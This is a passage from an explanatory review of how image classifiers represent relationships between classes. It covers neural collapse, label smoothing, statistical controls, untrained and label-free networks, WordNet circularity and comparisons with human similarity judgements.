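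In full collapse, a tabby is exactly as far from a dog as from a fire truck, and all the entries off the diagonal of the class-similarity matrix are the same. The correlation with WordNet is undefined because its formula divides by the variation in the distances, which is zero. Clustering software would still draw a tree, but it would break every tie by something irrelevant, such as the order of the classes in a file.

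The labels explain why training moves classes toward equal spacing. Several theoretical studies ignore the images and assume that each feature vector can be placed anywhere. The best arrangement is then symmetrical, because one-hot labels don't encode any two classes as more similar than any other two. In a real network, the images pull similar classes together while the labels push all classes equally far apart. The pull is stronger early on, but the push continues throughout training.

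Full collapse is a limit that ordinary networks stop well short of. Data augmentation, the usual practice of showing the network randomly altered copies of the pictures, makes perfect training accuracy hard to reach, so Papyan and colleagues switched it off. When Malashin and colleagues copied this recipe with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the classes moved only moderately towards equal distances. Adding mirror-image copies of the pictures prevented collapse. Even in the network that did approach collapse, WordNet's broad groups were still visible in a map of the class averages at the last epoch, although they had gradually weakened. Malashin and colleagues expect that a larger network trained for longer would lose them.

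*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10's training pictures but not on its test pictures. The feature vectors for new pictures of a tabby are still spread out, and some may well be nearer to "dog" than to "truck". A researcher who averages feature vectors over training pictures could therefore find hardly any class relationships in a network that still shows them on new pictures.

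### What survives the collapse

Even on the training pictures, the points may have more structure than they appear to. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) deliberately merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five odd pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the points collapsed into five clusters.

Inside each cluster, the two original classes were still separate. The researchers split each cluster in two with a clustering program, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier sorted test pictures into the ten original classes with more than 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18. It helped that the program was set to find two groups in each cluster, but the network's training labels had not distinguished airplanes from dogs.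 The separation within the clusters was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on class relationships, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, making 20 in all. Early in training, the feature vectors gathered into ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end, the 20 labels had separated, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the rest.

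This is an extreme case, because two random halves of the cat pictures have everything in common. The experiment doesn't settle whether the weaker resemblance between cats and dogs also survives, but evidence from CIFAR-100 suggests that it may. When Yang and colleagues trained a network only on CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together within one superclass, apart from its buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were mixed together in another. When the superclasses were random, their member classes stayed much more distinct. So the network's last layer still reflected degrees of similarity that its labels left out, though appearance alone could explain most of these examples.

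Yang and colleagues found the leftover structure in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. Its strength also varied with the training settings.

### Label smoothing

A common training trick can weaken class relationships without any need for extra-long training. Label smoothing replaces the 1 and 0s of a one-hot label with slightly softer numbers:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α/K

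Here K is the number of classes and α is usually about 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. People use this method because it makes networks less overconfident and often a little more accurate.

Unlike one-hot labels, smoothed labels penalise a network for dividing the leftover probability unevenly among the wrong classes, for example by giving a tabby a higher score for "dog" than for "truck". The ideal score for every wrong class is exactly ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, below the score for the right one.

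Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined how label smoothing changes the feature vectors. They chose two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and an unrelated one, the tench (a fish). Without smoothing, the two poodle classes lay close together, and individual poodle images varied in how near they were to the tench. With smoothing, that variation almost vanished, but the two poodle classes still overlapped, so smoothing had not removed every relationship. Both networks had an accuracy of 80.9 per cent, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

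Distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one's probabilities, provides a test that doesn't rely on looking at a picture. Müller and colleagues trained two large networks on handwritten digits. The one trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than the other (0.59 per cent against 0.67), but its student made more errors than the other's student (0.91 per cent against 0.74). The teachers also differed in one other training technique. In a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

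Later studies measured the distances between whole classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that smoothing pushed two similar ImageNet classes further apart in a ResNet-50, and treats this as an advantage because the classes become easier to tell apart. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports that ordinary smoothing put all the classes in a collection of clothing pictures at equal distances from one another. It proposes a variant that keeps each class compact but roughly preserves the relationships that one-hot training produces, so compact classes need not be equally spaced.

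Many leading ImageNet networks were trained with label smoothing, and people who download a network to draw a class tree may not know whether it was. Two networks with the same design and accuracy could give different trees because of this one training setting.

### What a single tree can show

A tree drawn from one layer at one checkpoint shows which classes that layer represented most similarly at that point in training. If a tree of the final layer has no "animals" group, the network may never have formed one, or it may have formed one in the first few epochs and later separated its members. Distinguishing between these cases requires earlier checkpoints.

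If the group is present, its strength still matters. A tree built from cosines that are only 0.0002 higher between related classes than between unrelated ones can have exactly the same shape as a tree built from cosines of 0.6 and 0.1. Its correlation with WordNet can also be just as high, because neither the shape nor the correlation depends on the size of the gap. Drawing the mergers at their true heights would show the difference, provided that the axis isn't stretched to fill the page. Reporting the typical distance between pictures of the same class would also help, since a gap between groups means little if it is tiny compared with that distance.

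Because the match with WordNet rises and then falls during training, the choice of epoch can also bias what gets published. A researcher who saves a network every few epochs and publishes the most sensible tree will tend to pick one from near the peak. Its groupings may be real at that epoch, but the tree will overstate how closely the finished network follows WordNet.

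## What untrained networks, raw images and other labels show

Several controls test how much of the structure comes from training on the labels. One is a checkpoint saved before the first epoch, when the weights are still random. If a tree built from that network already separates animals from vehicles, training did not create the split. Some controls are much stricter than others, so a result that passes a weak one may still fail a strict one.

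### Shuffling the class names

The easiest explanation to rule out is luck, and the permutation test does so in a few steps. A researcher computes the agreement between the network's class-similarity matrix and a reference table, such as WordNet's. The researcher then reassigns the class names in one table at random, so that the row and column for "cat" might become those for "truck", and computes the agreement again. After a few hundred shuffles, the p-value is

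p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real names) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added 1 counts the real order of the names, so with 200 shuffles p can't fall below 1/201, about 0.005. Each shuffle moves whole classes rather than single pairs, so the test accounts for pairs that share a class.

With CIFAR-10, we can count every outcome instead of shuffling. There are 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 ways to split ten classes into six and four. Suppose the top fork of a tree separates six classes from the other four, and all such splits are equally likely. It will then match the six animals and four vehicles by luck once in 210 times. (The figure of 1 in 945 for random merging is lower because random merging produces a six-four split at the top only two times in nine.)

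With so few classes, a single mistake can greatly weaken the result. If one animal and one vehicle change places, 24 of the 210 possible splits are equally good and one is better, so p rises from 0.005 to 25/210, or 0.12.

Brust and Denzler's link between visual similarity and WordNet passed a shuffle test, and Malashin and colleagues used random superclasses for the same purpose. But a program that only counted straight edges might also pass, because vehicles have more of them than animals do. The test checks only whether the real names fit better than chance, so it can't distinguish what a network learned from what was already in the pixels.

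### Scores that rise without any relationship

Shuffling also reveals a fault in some scores that researchers use to compare networks. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some of the scores used to support the hypothesis rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

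One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of similarities between items. For two unrelated sets of random vectors it comes to roughly

d / (n + d)

where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and vectors of 1,000 numbers, two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.5. The inflation comes largely from including each item's similarity to itself, as Brust and Denzler's tables did.

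Chance agreement affects scores based on neighbours much less. If each network lists the k nearest neighbours of every item, the lists from two unrelated networks will overlap by a proportion of about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 1,000 classes and ten neighbours each, that is about 1 per cent, or an average of 0.1 shared neighbours per class. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the neighbourhoods of "hen" and "holster" that recur across network designs in *How Far Is Too Far?*.

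Searching for the best-matching layers inflates scores as well. Two networks of 24 layers offer 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 scores will look impressive even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search inside every shuffle, so that luck gets the same number of chances as the real data. They then rescale the result:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

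Only about 5 per cent of shuffles score above the threshold, and any score below it counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues tried this calibration on 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but that there is little evidence of agreement on the overall arrangement.

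Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating the score for the best of many layer pairs can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between model size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated scores kept the direction of the original trend, so they regard the question as open.

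*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration and also looks at the shortest network of links that joins all the items, which single linkage follows when it builds a tree. It reports that these links converge too. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by two models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so they add little evidence about the larger structure.

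These studies compare individual pictures and captions rather than classes, but the same distinction applies to class trees. The lowest branches of a tree depend on close neighbours, while the split between animals and artefacts depends on the overall arrangement. Two networks' trees can match in their lowest branches without matching in that split.

### Raw pictures and random weights

Some category structure exists before any learning. Deselaers and Ferrari recovered part of WordNet from a coarse grid of edge directions. A convolutional network with random weights can also produce some of this structure, because it combines neighbouring pixels whatever its weights are, and similar pictures tend to give similar feature vectors.

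*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) found individual units in a randomly initialised AlexNet that responded selectively to one of nine kinds of object, such as beds or chairs. The pictures were matched for brightness and contrast, and the objects' size and position were controlled, so these properties don't explain the selectivity. This weakens the vehicle neurons that Alsallakh and colleagues found in GoogLeNet as evidence of learned class relationships. A layer with tens of thousands of units may contain a few that suit a given category by chance, and only a comparison with an untrained copy would show how many training adds.

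Across whole networks, training greatly increases agreement with human judgements. Mahner used THINGS, a collection of judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Guessing matches a person's choice 33.3 per cent of the time. Untrained networks matched 35.2 per cent of the time and trained ones 43.8 per cent, so random weights account for less than a fifth of the trained networks' advantage over guessing.

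The same study measured how often each dimension of similarity recurs across 162 vision models, using a shuffle to remove chance agreement. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. Preserving the same pixel statistics therefore doesn't fully explain why trained networks agree.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, come closest to testing class trees directly. They clustered the feature vectors of 27 kinds of network and compared the clusters with 20 broad categories made by human raters, such as animals, tools and vehicles. For a baseline, they made ten random versions of each of three untrained designs. Their score was adjusted mutual information:

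AMI = (I − E) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E)

I measures how much you can learn about an object's human category from its cluster, and E is the value of I expected by chance. H₁ and H₂ measure how varied the clusters and categories are, respectively. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. It has the same form as the calibrated score above.

Networks trained on ImageNet's labels scored well above the untrained ones. In a map of the feature vectors, objects grouped by category for the trained networks but showed no visible structure for the untrained ones. So much of the grouping comes from training, but this comparison can't show whether the labels or just the pictures were responsible.

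### Pictures without labels

Some networks learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, for instance, the network receives two altered copies of the same picture, and training moves their feature vectors closer together and further from those of other pictures. Nothing in training indicates that two photographs both show cats.

Takahashi and colleagues found that contrastive networks, which train without labels, formed broad categories nearly as well as networks trained on labels. Both kinds had correlations of around 0.4 with people's similarity judgements. A network that had learned, also without labels, to fill in missing patches of pictures reached only about 0.1 and formed poor clusters.

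Labels made more difference to the details. A program tried to match each of 1,854 objects in a network's table to the same object in the human table, using only the pattern of distances. It got about 10 per cent right for some label-trained networks, but did no better than chance for contrastive networks. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the difference to "linguistic information", but a one-hot label only indicates which pictures share a name.

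*Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) suggests what networks group together when they are trained without labels. It examined a network trained only to remove noise from pictures. One cluster contained various round objects, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against blue. These clusters only partly match ImageNet's classes, and they are much like the groups Wan and colleagues had in mind when they described class relationships as visual.

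*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compared networks' confusions on CIFAR-10 with those of human participants. A contrastive network, trained without labels, had confusions that resembled people's in both its early and late layers, so labels are not necessary for humanlike mistakes about cats and dogs. The early layers of a network trained with labels matched people's confusions less well.

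### Other labels for the same pictures

The most direct way to measure the labels' effect is to change them while keeping the pictures and the network the same. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, Mehta and Bonner (*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, 2026) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 very broad ones.

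They derived most of these broad classes from existing networks. They ran every training picture through a network such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, and found the direction in which the feature vectors varied most. Splitting the pictures at the median along this direction gave two classes. Splitting them along the next direction as well gave four, and six splits gave 64. For CLIP, the first split separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second direction ran from large cats at one end to fruit on branches at the other.

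Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from scratch on about a million pictures. Within each design, they used the same training recipe for every set of labels. They compared the networks with people's judgements from THINGS. They chose each network's best layer using 370 objects and measured its agreement with people on the other 1,484, so that searching through layers would not inflate the result.

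A network trained on only eight classes agreed with people more closely than one trained on all 1,000. It did better on 82 per cent of individual objects and, on average, in all ten groups of objects, such as living things and clothing. It even agreed with people more closely than CLIP, which had supplied its labels. The advantage held for a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer. Networks trained with broad labels on just 10,000 pictures still did better than the network that had learned 1,000 classes from the full collection.

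The broad labels came from networks that already contained a great deal of knowledge, so Mehta and Bonner tried labels from other sources:

- Eight handmade classes, combining natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat the 1,000 classes on human judgements, though not by as much as CLIP's.
- WordNet categories did so from ten classes upwards.
- Classes cut from raw pixels led to networks whose match with high-level visual areas in human and monkey brains was worse than an untrained network's.

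The last result shows that training on the wrong groups can be worse than no training. The others suggest that how clearly broad categories stand out depends strongly on the labels, not only on the pictures. In a plot of the eight-class network's feature vectors, animals, food and vehicles formed separate regions, as they did in the human data, but in the 1,000-class network they were much more diffuse.

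Label smoothing may exaggerate the contrast. All the networks were trained with it, and it pushes classes towards equal distances from each other. With 1,000 classes, this weakens the relationships among all of them, but with eight, it mainly spreads out the broad groups. The effect may be modest, because the researchers picked each network's best layer, which was not necessarily the last.

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) compared a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with one trained on 308 everyday categories such as "dog". The tree from the everyday-category network had clear branches for natural and artificial things, although the labels didn't include that distinction. The tree from the 1,000-class network had no clear structure. The everyday-category network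 also accounted for more of the variation in human similarity ratings, 57 per cent against 38 per cent.

However, Peterson and colleagues retrained one network and downloaded the other, an InceptionV3. The original training recipe for that design included label smoothing, which could explain some of the lack of clear structure in its tree. They also mention that a different network trained on the 1,000 classes had matched human ratings about as well as their network trained on everyday labels. Mehta and Bonner's networks all had matching training recipes, so they are better evidence that broad labels help.

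### What labels leave to the pictures

A network can also learn distinctions that its labels omit. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet on 127 broad classes, then checked whether its features placed pictures of macaques, for example, nearest to other macaques. Accuracy on classes missing from its labels was only about 15 per cent lower than after training on all 1,000 classes.

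There is a limit to how broad the training labels can be. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) trained a network on only 11 broad classes, and the network's features separated the 1,000 finer classes worse than those of a network trained without labels. Adding the 11 classes to label-free training raised the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour had the right class from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent.

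Huh and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether training on narrow classes teaches a network the broad ones. They compared accuracy on each broad class with the average accuracy on the narrow classes inside it. If mistakes stay within the broad class, accuracy on the broad class will be much higher. It was for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, but not for tools or home appliances. Mistakes are more likely to fall within a large class by chance, so the measure isn't perfect, but the pattern fits the view that the relationships are visual.

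Training a network on random labels is a further control, because the network is still trained but its categories are meaningless. In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) trained one network on 683 real categories and another on pictures assigned to categories at random. They compared each network's similarities among 118 pictures with brain recordings from 15 people. The network trained on random labels matched the recordings less well than the one trained on real labels in every brain region they examined. But in the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched better than the one trained on real labels. Mehta and Bonner found the same in monkeys ten years later, so a match with early visual areas is poor evidence of learned categories.

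The training task matters even when every network sees the same pictures. Mahner compared 25 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks with one image collection. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes developed the dimensions most widely shared with other models, and the one trained to remove noise developed the least shared. All 25 scored well below the typical model in the study, so a sensible task was not enough to produce widely shared dimensions.

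### WordNet on both sides of the comparison

A network trained on ImageNet can pass all these controls and still agree with WordNet partly because of how ImageNet was built. ImageNet's makers collected its pictures by searching for WordNet's nouns, so WordNet's editors had already decided which things got their own class. A dataset with one class for all dogs and a hundred for chairs would produce a very different table.

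A network that could only tell dogs from non-dogs would still agree with WordNet to some extent, because WordNet puts dog breeds close together and far from most other things. Dogs make up more than 10 per cent of ImageNet. If 100 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, 4,950 pairs of classes join two dogs and 90,000 join a dog to something else, which together make up 19 per cent of all pairs.

The broadest division, between animals and artificial objects, has a similar effect. Filus and Żarski show that WordNet's similarity tables for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet fall into these two blocks. Any network that separates them will agree fairly well with WordNet, even if its finer relationships are wrong. Measuring agreement separately within each block would remove this advantage.

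Superclasses taken from WordNet can also be very uneven. According to *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026), cutting the hierarchy into ten groups by depth gives a division dominated by "animal". When one group is that large, a network will often pick the right group by chance.

Shuffling the class names doesn't remove the circularity, because the real names go with pictures that were selected partly using WordNet. Training on ImageNet without labels doesn't remove it either, because the network is still trained on ImageNet's many dog pictures. Better evidence comes from SEER, one of the contrastive networks that Takahashi and colleagues tested, which was trained without labels on a billion Instagram pictures. WordNet wasn't used to choose those pictures, although people had still decided what to photograph. SEER's clusters also matched the 20 human categories far better than an untrained network's did.

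## Whether the relationships match human judgements

Dictionary editors compiled WordNet's hierarchy, in which a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. A network could match this hierarchy well and human judgements badly, or the reverse. Researchers can only measure the match with human judgements by asking people.

### Collecting the judgements

The most direct way to measure human similarity judgements is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate how similar they are, say from 1 to 9. This is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, and 360 pictures make 64,620 pairs. Arrangement tasks are quicker because participants move many pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together, so one arrangement gives a distance for every pair. But a flat screen can't show every pattern of similarity. For instance, four equally different objects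 can't all be placed the same distance apart.

People can pick the odd one out of three pictures without rating similarity on a scale, and the third picture provides context for comparing the other two. They group a dog with a cat if the third picture is a truck, but may group the dog with the third picture if it shows a wolf.

THINGS, the collection that Mehta and Bonner used, has about 4.7 million of these choices from about 12,000 people. Its 1,854 objects can form more than a billion triplets, so the choices cover less than half a per cent. Researchers fill the gaps by fitting a model that represents each object as a few dozen numbers, which they adjust until the model predicts the recorded choices. Mahner and colleagues got 68 numbers per object. They define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would keep them together, across many third objects.

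### Comparing people with a network

To compare a network with human judgements, researchers usually use representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that works much like the comparison with WordNet. They show the same pictures to people and to the network, make a table of distances between the pictures for each, rank the pairs in each table from closest to furthest, and correlate the two rankings.

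Here is a made-up example with four pictures:

| Pair | People's distance | Rank | Network's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard, dog | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Lizard, fern | 0.60 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Dog, fern | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Dog, truck | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Lizard, truck | 0.90 | 5 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Fern, truck | 0.95 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

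ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Only the first two pairs differ, by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

A high RSA score can look like near-perfect agreement and still hide a disagreement about whether there is a group of animals at all. If we show the lizard, the dog and the fern together, people will pick the fern as the odd one out, but the network will pick the dog. A tree built from people's distances starts by joining the two animals, while the network's tree starts by joining the lizard to the fern.

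The score also depends on the layer. In tests with geometric shapes, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks always matched people best at the final layer, while Vision Transformers trained on captioned pictures matched them best in the middle layers.

### Good on near neighbours, poor on broad groups

The most detailed evidence on where networks and people disagree comes from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They collected odd-one-out choices for three kinds of triplet: two pictures from one class and a third from another, three subtly different pictures from the same category, and three pictures from very different categories.

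People don't always agree, so the researchers also measured how well one person's choice predicts another's. Muttenthaler and colleagues had 473 participants. For each triplet, they set one person's answer aside, checked whether it matched the majority of the others, and repeated this for everyone who had seen the triplet. If four people remove the truck and one removes the dog, the agreement is 80 per cent. Guessing would give about 33 per cent on the networks' side of this table:

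| Triplet | Agreement among people | Networks before adjustment | Networks after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures from one class | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Three very different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |

A plain classifier, a Vision Transformer trained on labels, scored lowest, at 36.1 per cent. On broad categories it closed only about a tenth of the gap between chance and human agreement, while DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without labels, closed 84 per cent. But a larger label-trained Vision Transformer scored highest of all on triplets with two pictures from the same class.

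This is compatible with the finding that 90 per cent or more of a classifier's mistakes confuse one animal with another or one artefact with another. A mistake shows only which wrong class is nearest to a picture. The broad triplets contain no near neighbours and test how categories such as animals, food and vehicles relate to one another. Training on one-hot labels does little to constrain how a network arranges such distant classes.

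Part of the classifier's failure may come from how similarity was measured. For THINGS, at least, Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated the similarity of two pictures as the dot product of their feature vectors, without scaling the vectors to the same length. A picture with a long vector can then seem similar to almost every other picture. The test is worth repeating with cosine similarity.

People also agree least on the broad triplets, where the plain classifier does worst, so the human standard is least clear there. Given a dog, a banana and a truck, one person may reasonably remove the truck because it was never alive, and another may reasonably remove the dog because it is the only one that moves by itself.

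### Teaching networks to judge as people do

Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the networks in three steps. First, they fitted a linear transformation to the feature vectors of SigLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, so that its odd-one-out choices resembled the human choices in THINGS. The transformed model matched 61.7 per cent of people's choices on new triplets, close to the team's estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent. Next, they used this "teacher" to pick the odd one out in 10 million triplets of ImageNet pictures. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's choices and its confidence in each, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

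The adjusted networks scored higher than people on broad triplets, but this doesn't mean they judge similarity better. The test compares a network's answers with the majority answer, so a network that always gives the majority answer scores 100 per cent, even on triplets where people agree only 80 per cent of the time.

Before the adjustment, the plain classifier put lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, lizards were close to other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over triplets they find difficult, and on the broad triplets the correlation between their response times and the networks' uncertainty rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

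The teacher learned its adjustment from people's choices, not from WordNet. Yet when Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted ImageNet's pictures into broad WordNet categories, they found that pictures from the same category had tended to move together and pictures from different ones had moved apart. WordNet's broad categories therefore resemble the groups people make, at least on average. Agreement with WordNet is some evidence of agreement with people, though it can't replace asking them.

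The unadjusted scores are the relevant ones for judging what ordinary classifiers learn, because the adjusted networks were taught the relationships that the test measures. These scores don't depend only on the network's design, since Mehta and Bonner raised agreement with people just by training on broader labels. Choosing more natural pictures doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection designed to be closer to what people see in everyday life, had severe difficulty matching the human judgements.

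### How people and networks see rocks

Researchers can ask large models that handle both text and pictures how similar two pictures are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. The models rated every pair from 1 to 9, as people had done in earlier research. For networks that can't answer questions, such as the classifier ResNet-50, the researchers measured similarity by the distance between feature vectors.

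They turned each set of similarities into a map with eight dimensions, then rotated and stretched it to fit the human data. People had rated the rocks on seven properties, including lightness, grain size and shininess, so the researchers could check which of these a model shared with people. They also tested whether each map could predict how people classified 120 rocks into ten categories. Their prediction rule assumes that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember from each category:

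similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The greater a rock's total similarity to a category's examples, the more often people should choose that category. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

| Source of the map | Average match with human dimensions | Match on red–green hue | Variation in people's classifications explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% |
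| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

ResNet-50 had the weakest match, but still reached 0.69 on lightness and 0.76 on grain size. A plain classifier shares some of the dimensions people use to compare rocks, though by this measure it does not capture hue.

Similarity ratings from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, predicted people's classifications better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that its ratings are a less noisy version of human ones, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. The comparison with ResNet-50 is less fair because GPT-4o was shown both rocks at once and asked about their appearance, while ResNet-50 processed each picture separately. This probably explains some of the difference between the two models.

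The number of dimensions also mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, its match on hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings already contained the information about hue, but the eight-dimensional map had lost much of it.

### Plausible trees and accurate networks

Ratings and odd-one-out choices don't directly test a class tree. Schwalbe and colleagues compared whole trees with three ontologies (SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago), which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. They used 13 networks from four families (CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA and SigLIP) and four picture collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB, which has 200 kinds of bird). All 13 learned from captioned pictures, so they aren't plain classifiers, and language may have influenced even the trees built from pictures alone.

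To score a tree's plausibility, the researchers replaced each branch with the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the classes below it. They then scored every step from a branch down to one of its children:

score of a step = the smaller of 1 and 2/δ

Here δ is the number of levels between the two concepts in the ontology, and a step with no downward path scores 0. The step from "animal" to "canine" skips only "mammal", so it scores 1, while a step of four levels scores 0.5. The tree's plausibility is the average score of its steps.

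This score is lenient. The classes below a child are always among those below its parent, so if the ontology is a simple tree, there is always a downward path from the parent's concept to the child's. Even a random class tree would get some credit, so a plausibility score means little until we know how random trees score.

The researchers measured faithfulness by using the tree to classify pictures. Starting at the top, they moved each picture to the nearer of the two branches at every fork until it reached a class. They divided the resulting accuracy by the network's ordinary accuracy, which comes from picking the class with the nearest vector. The averages depended strongly on whether the class vectors came from pictures or from written descriptions:

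| Class vectors from | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy using the tree | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 74% | 49% | 63% |
| Both | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Descriptions | 52% | 25% | 39% |

Trees built from descriptions were more plausible than those built from pictures, but only by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is statistically significant but varied a lot, with a spread of 0.032. Pictures had a much larger advantage in accuracy, about 22 percentage points. It would be misleading to conclude that only text gives a network human categories.

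Accuracy and plausibility were negatively correlated, at about −0.45 for SUMO, −0.29 for Yago and −0.21 for OpenCyc. Accuracy therefore accounts for at most about 20 per cent of the variation in plausibility, and only 4 per cent for OpenCyc. If the correlations combine trees built from pictures with trees built from descriptions, some of the effect may reflect the difference between those two sources. Schwalbe and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off, but Muttenthaler and colleagues' results suggest it isn't inevitable. After learning human judgements, their networks got better at recognising a class from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

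Faithfulness fell as the number of classes grew, from 94 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 26 per cent on ImageNet. A tree can summarise a network's similarities between ten classes quite well, but with a thousand classes it leaves out most of the information needed to classify pictures.

The ontologies are also only a substitute for human judgement. They don't record how people group things in everyday life, and Schwalbe and colleagues used existing links from WordNet to place each concept in them. Nobody in the study judged whether a tree looked sensible.

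### The same distances from different features

Even if the relationships matched human judgements perfectly, we would not know what produced the match. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can have almost the same pattern of distances while responding to completely different features of the pictures.

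Researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained a second on the same pictures with a single pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between classes. For example, if the first network treated cats and dogs as similar, the cat pixel and the dog pixel were close together. The second network learned to classify by the pixel alone, and did little better than guessing without it. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two networks trained on ordinary pictures.

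That required carefully chosen positions, which are unlikely to arise by accident, so in another experiment the researchers used only a rough hierarchy. They took pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. They placed the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, with faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The distances in this network matched recordings from the human visual cortex as closely as the distances in a network trained on natural pictures did. When the researchers put the pixels in random positions, the match was significantly worse.

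Real photographs don't contain such pixels, but colour, texture and background may well follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in all three more than either resembles a ship. A network that used only texture could therefore match the judgements of people who were thinking about animals. Switching from RSA to odd-one-out choices doesn't rule this out, because a network's choice is calculated from the distances.

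Dujmović and colleagues show experimentally that misleading matches are possible, and argue that they are likely in common datasets, but they did not show that any published match is misleading. In their networks, the match disappeared when they removed the pixel, so changing one property of the pictures at a time can reveal what a match depends on. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends the same approach.

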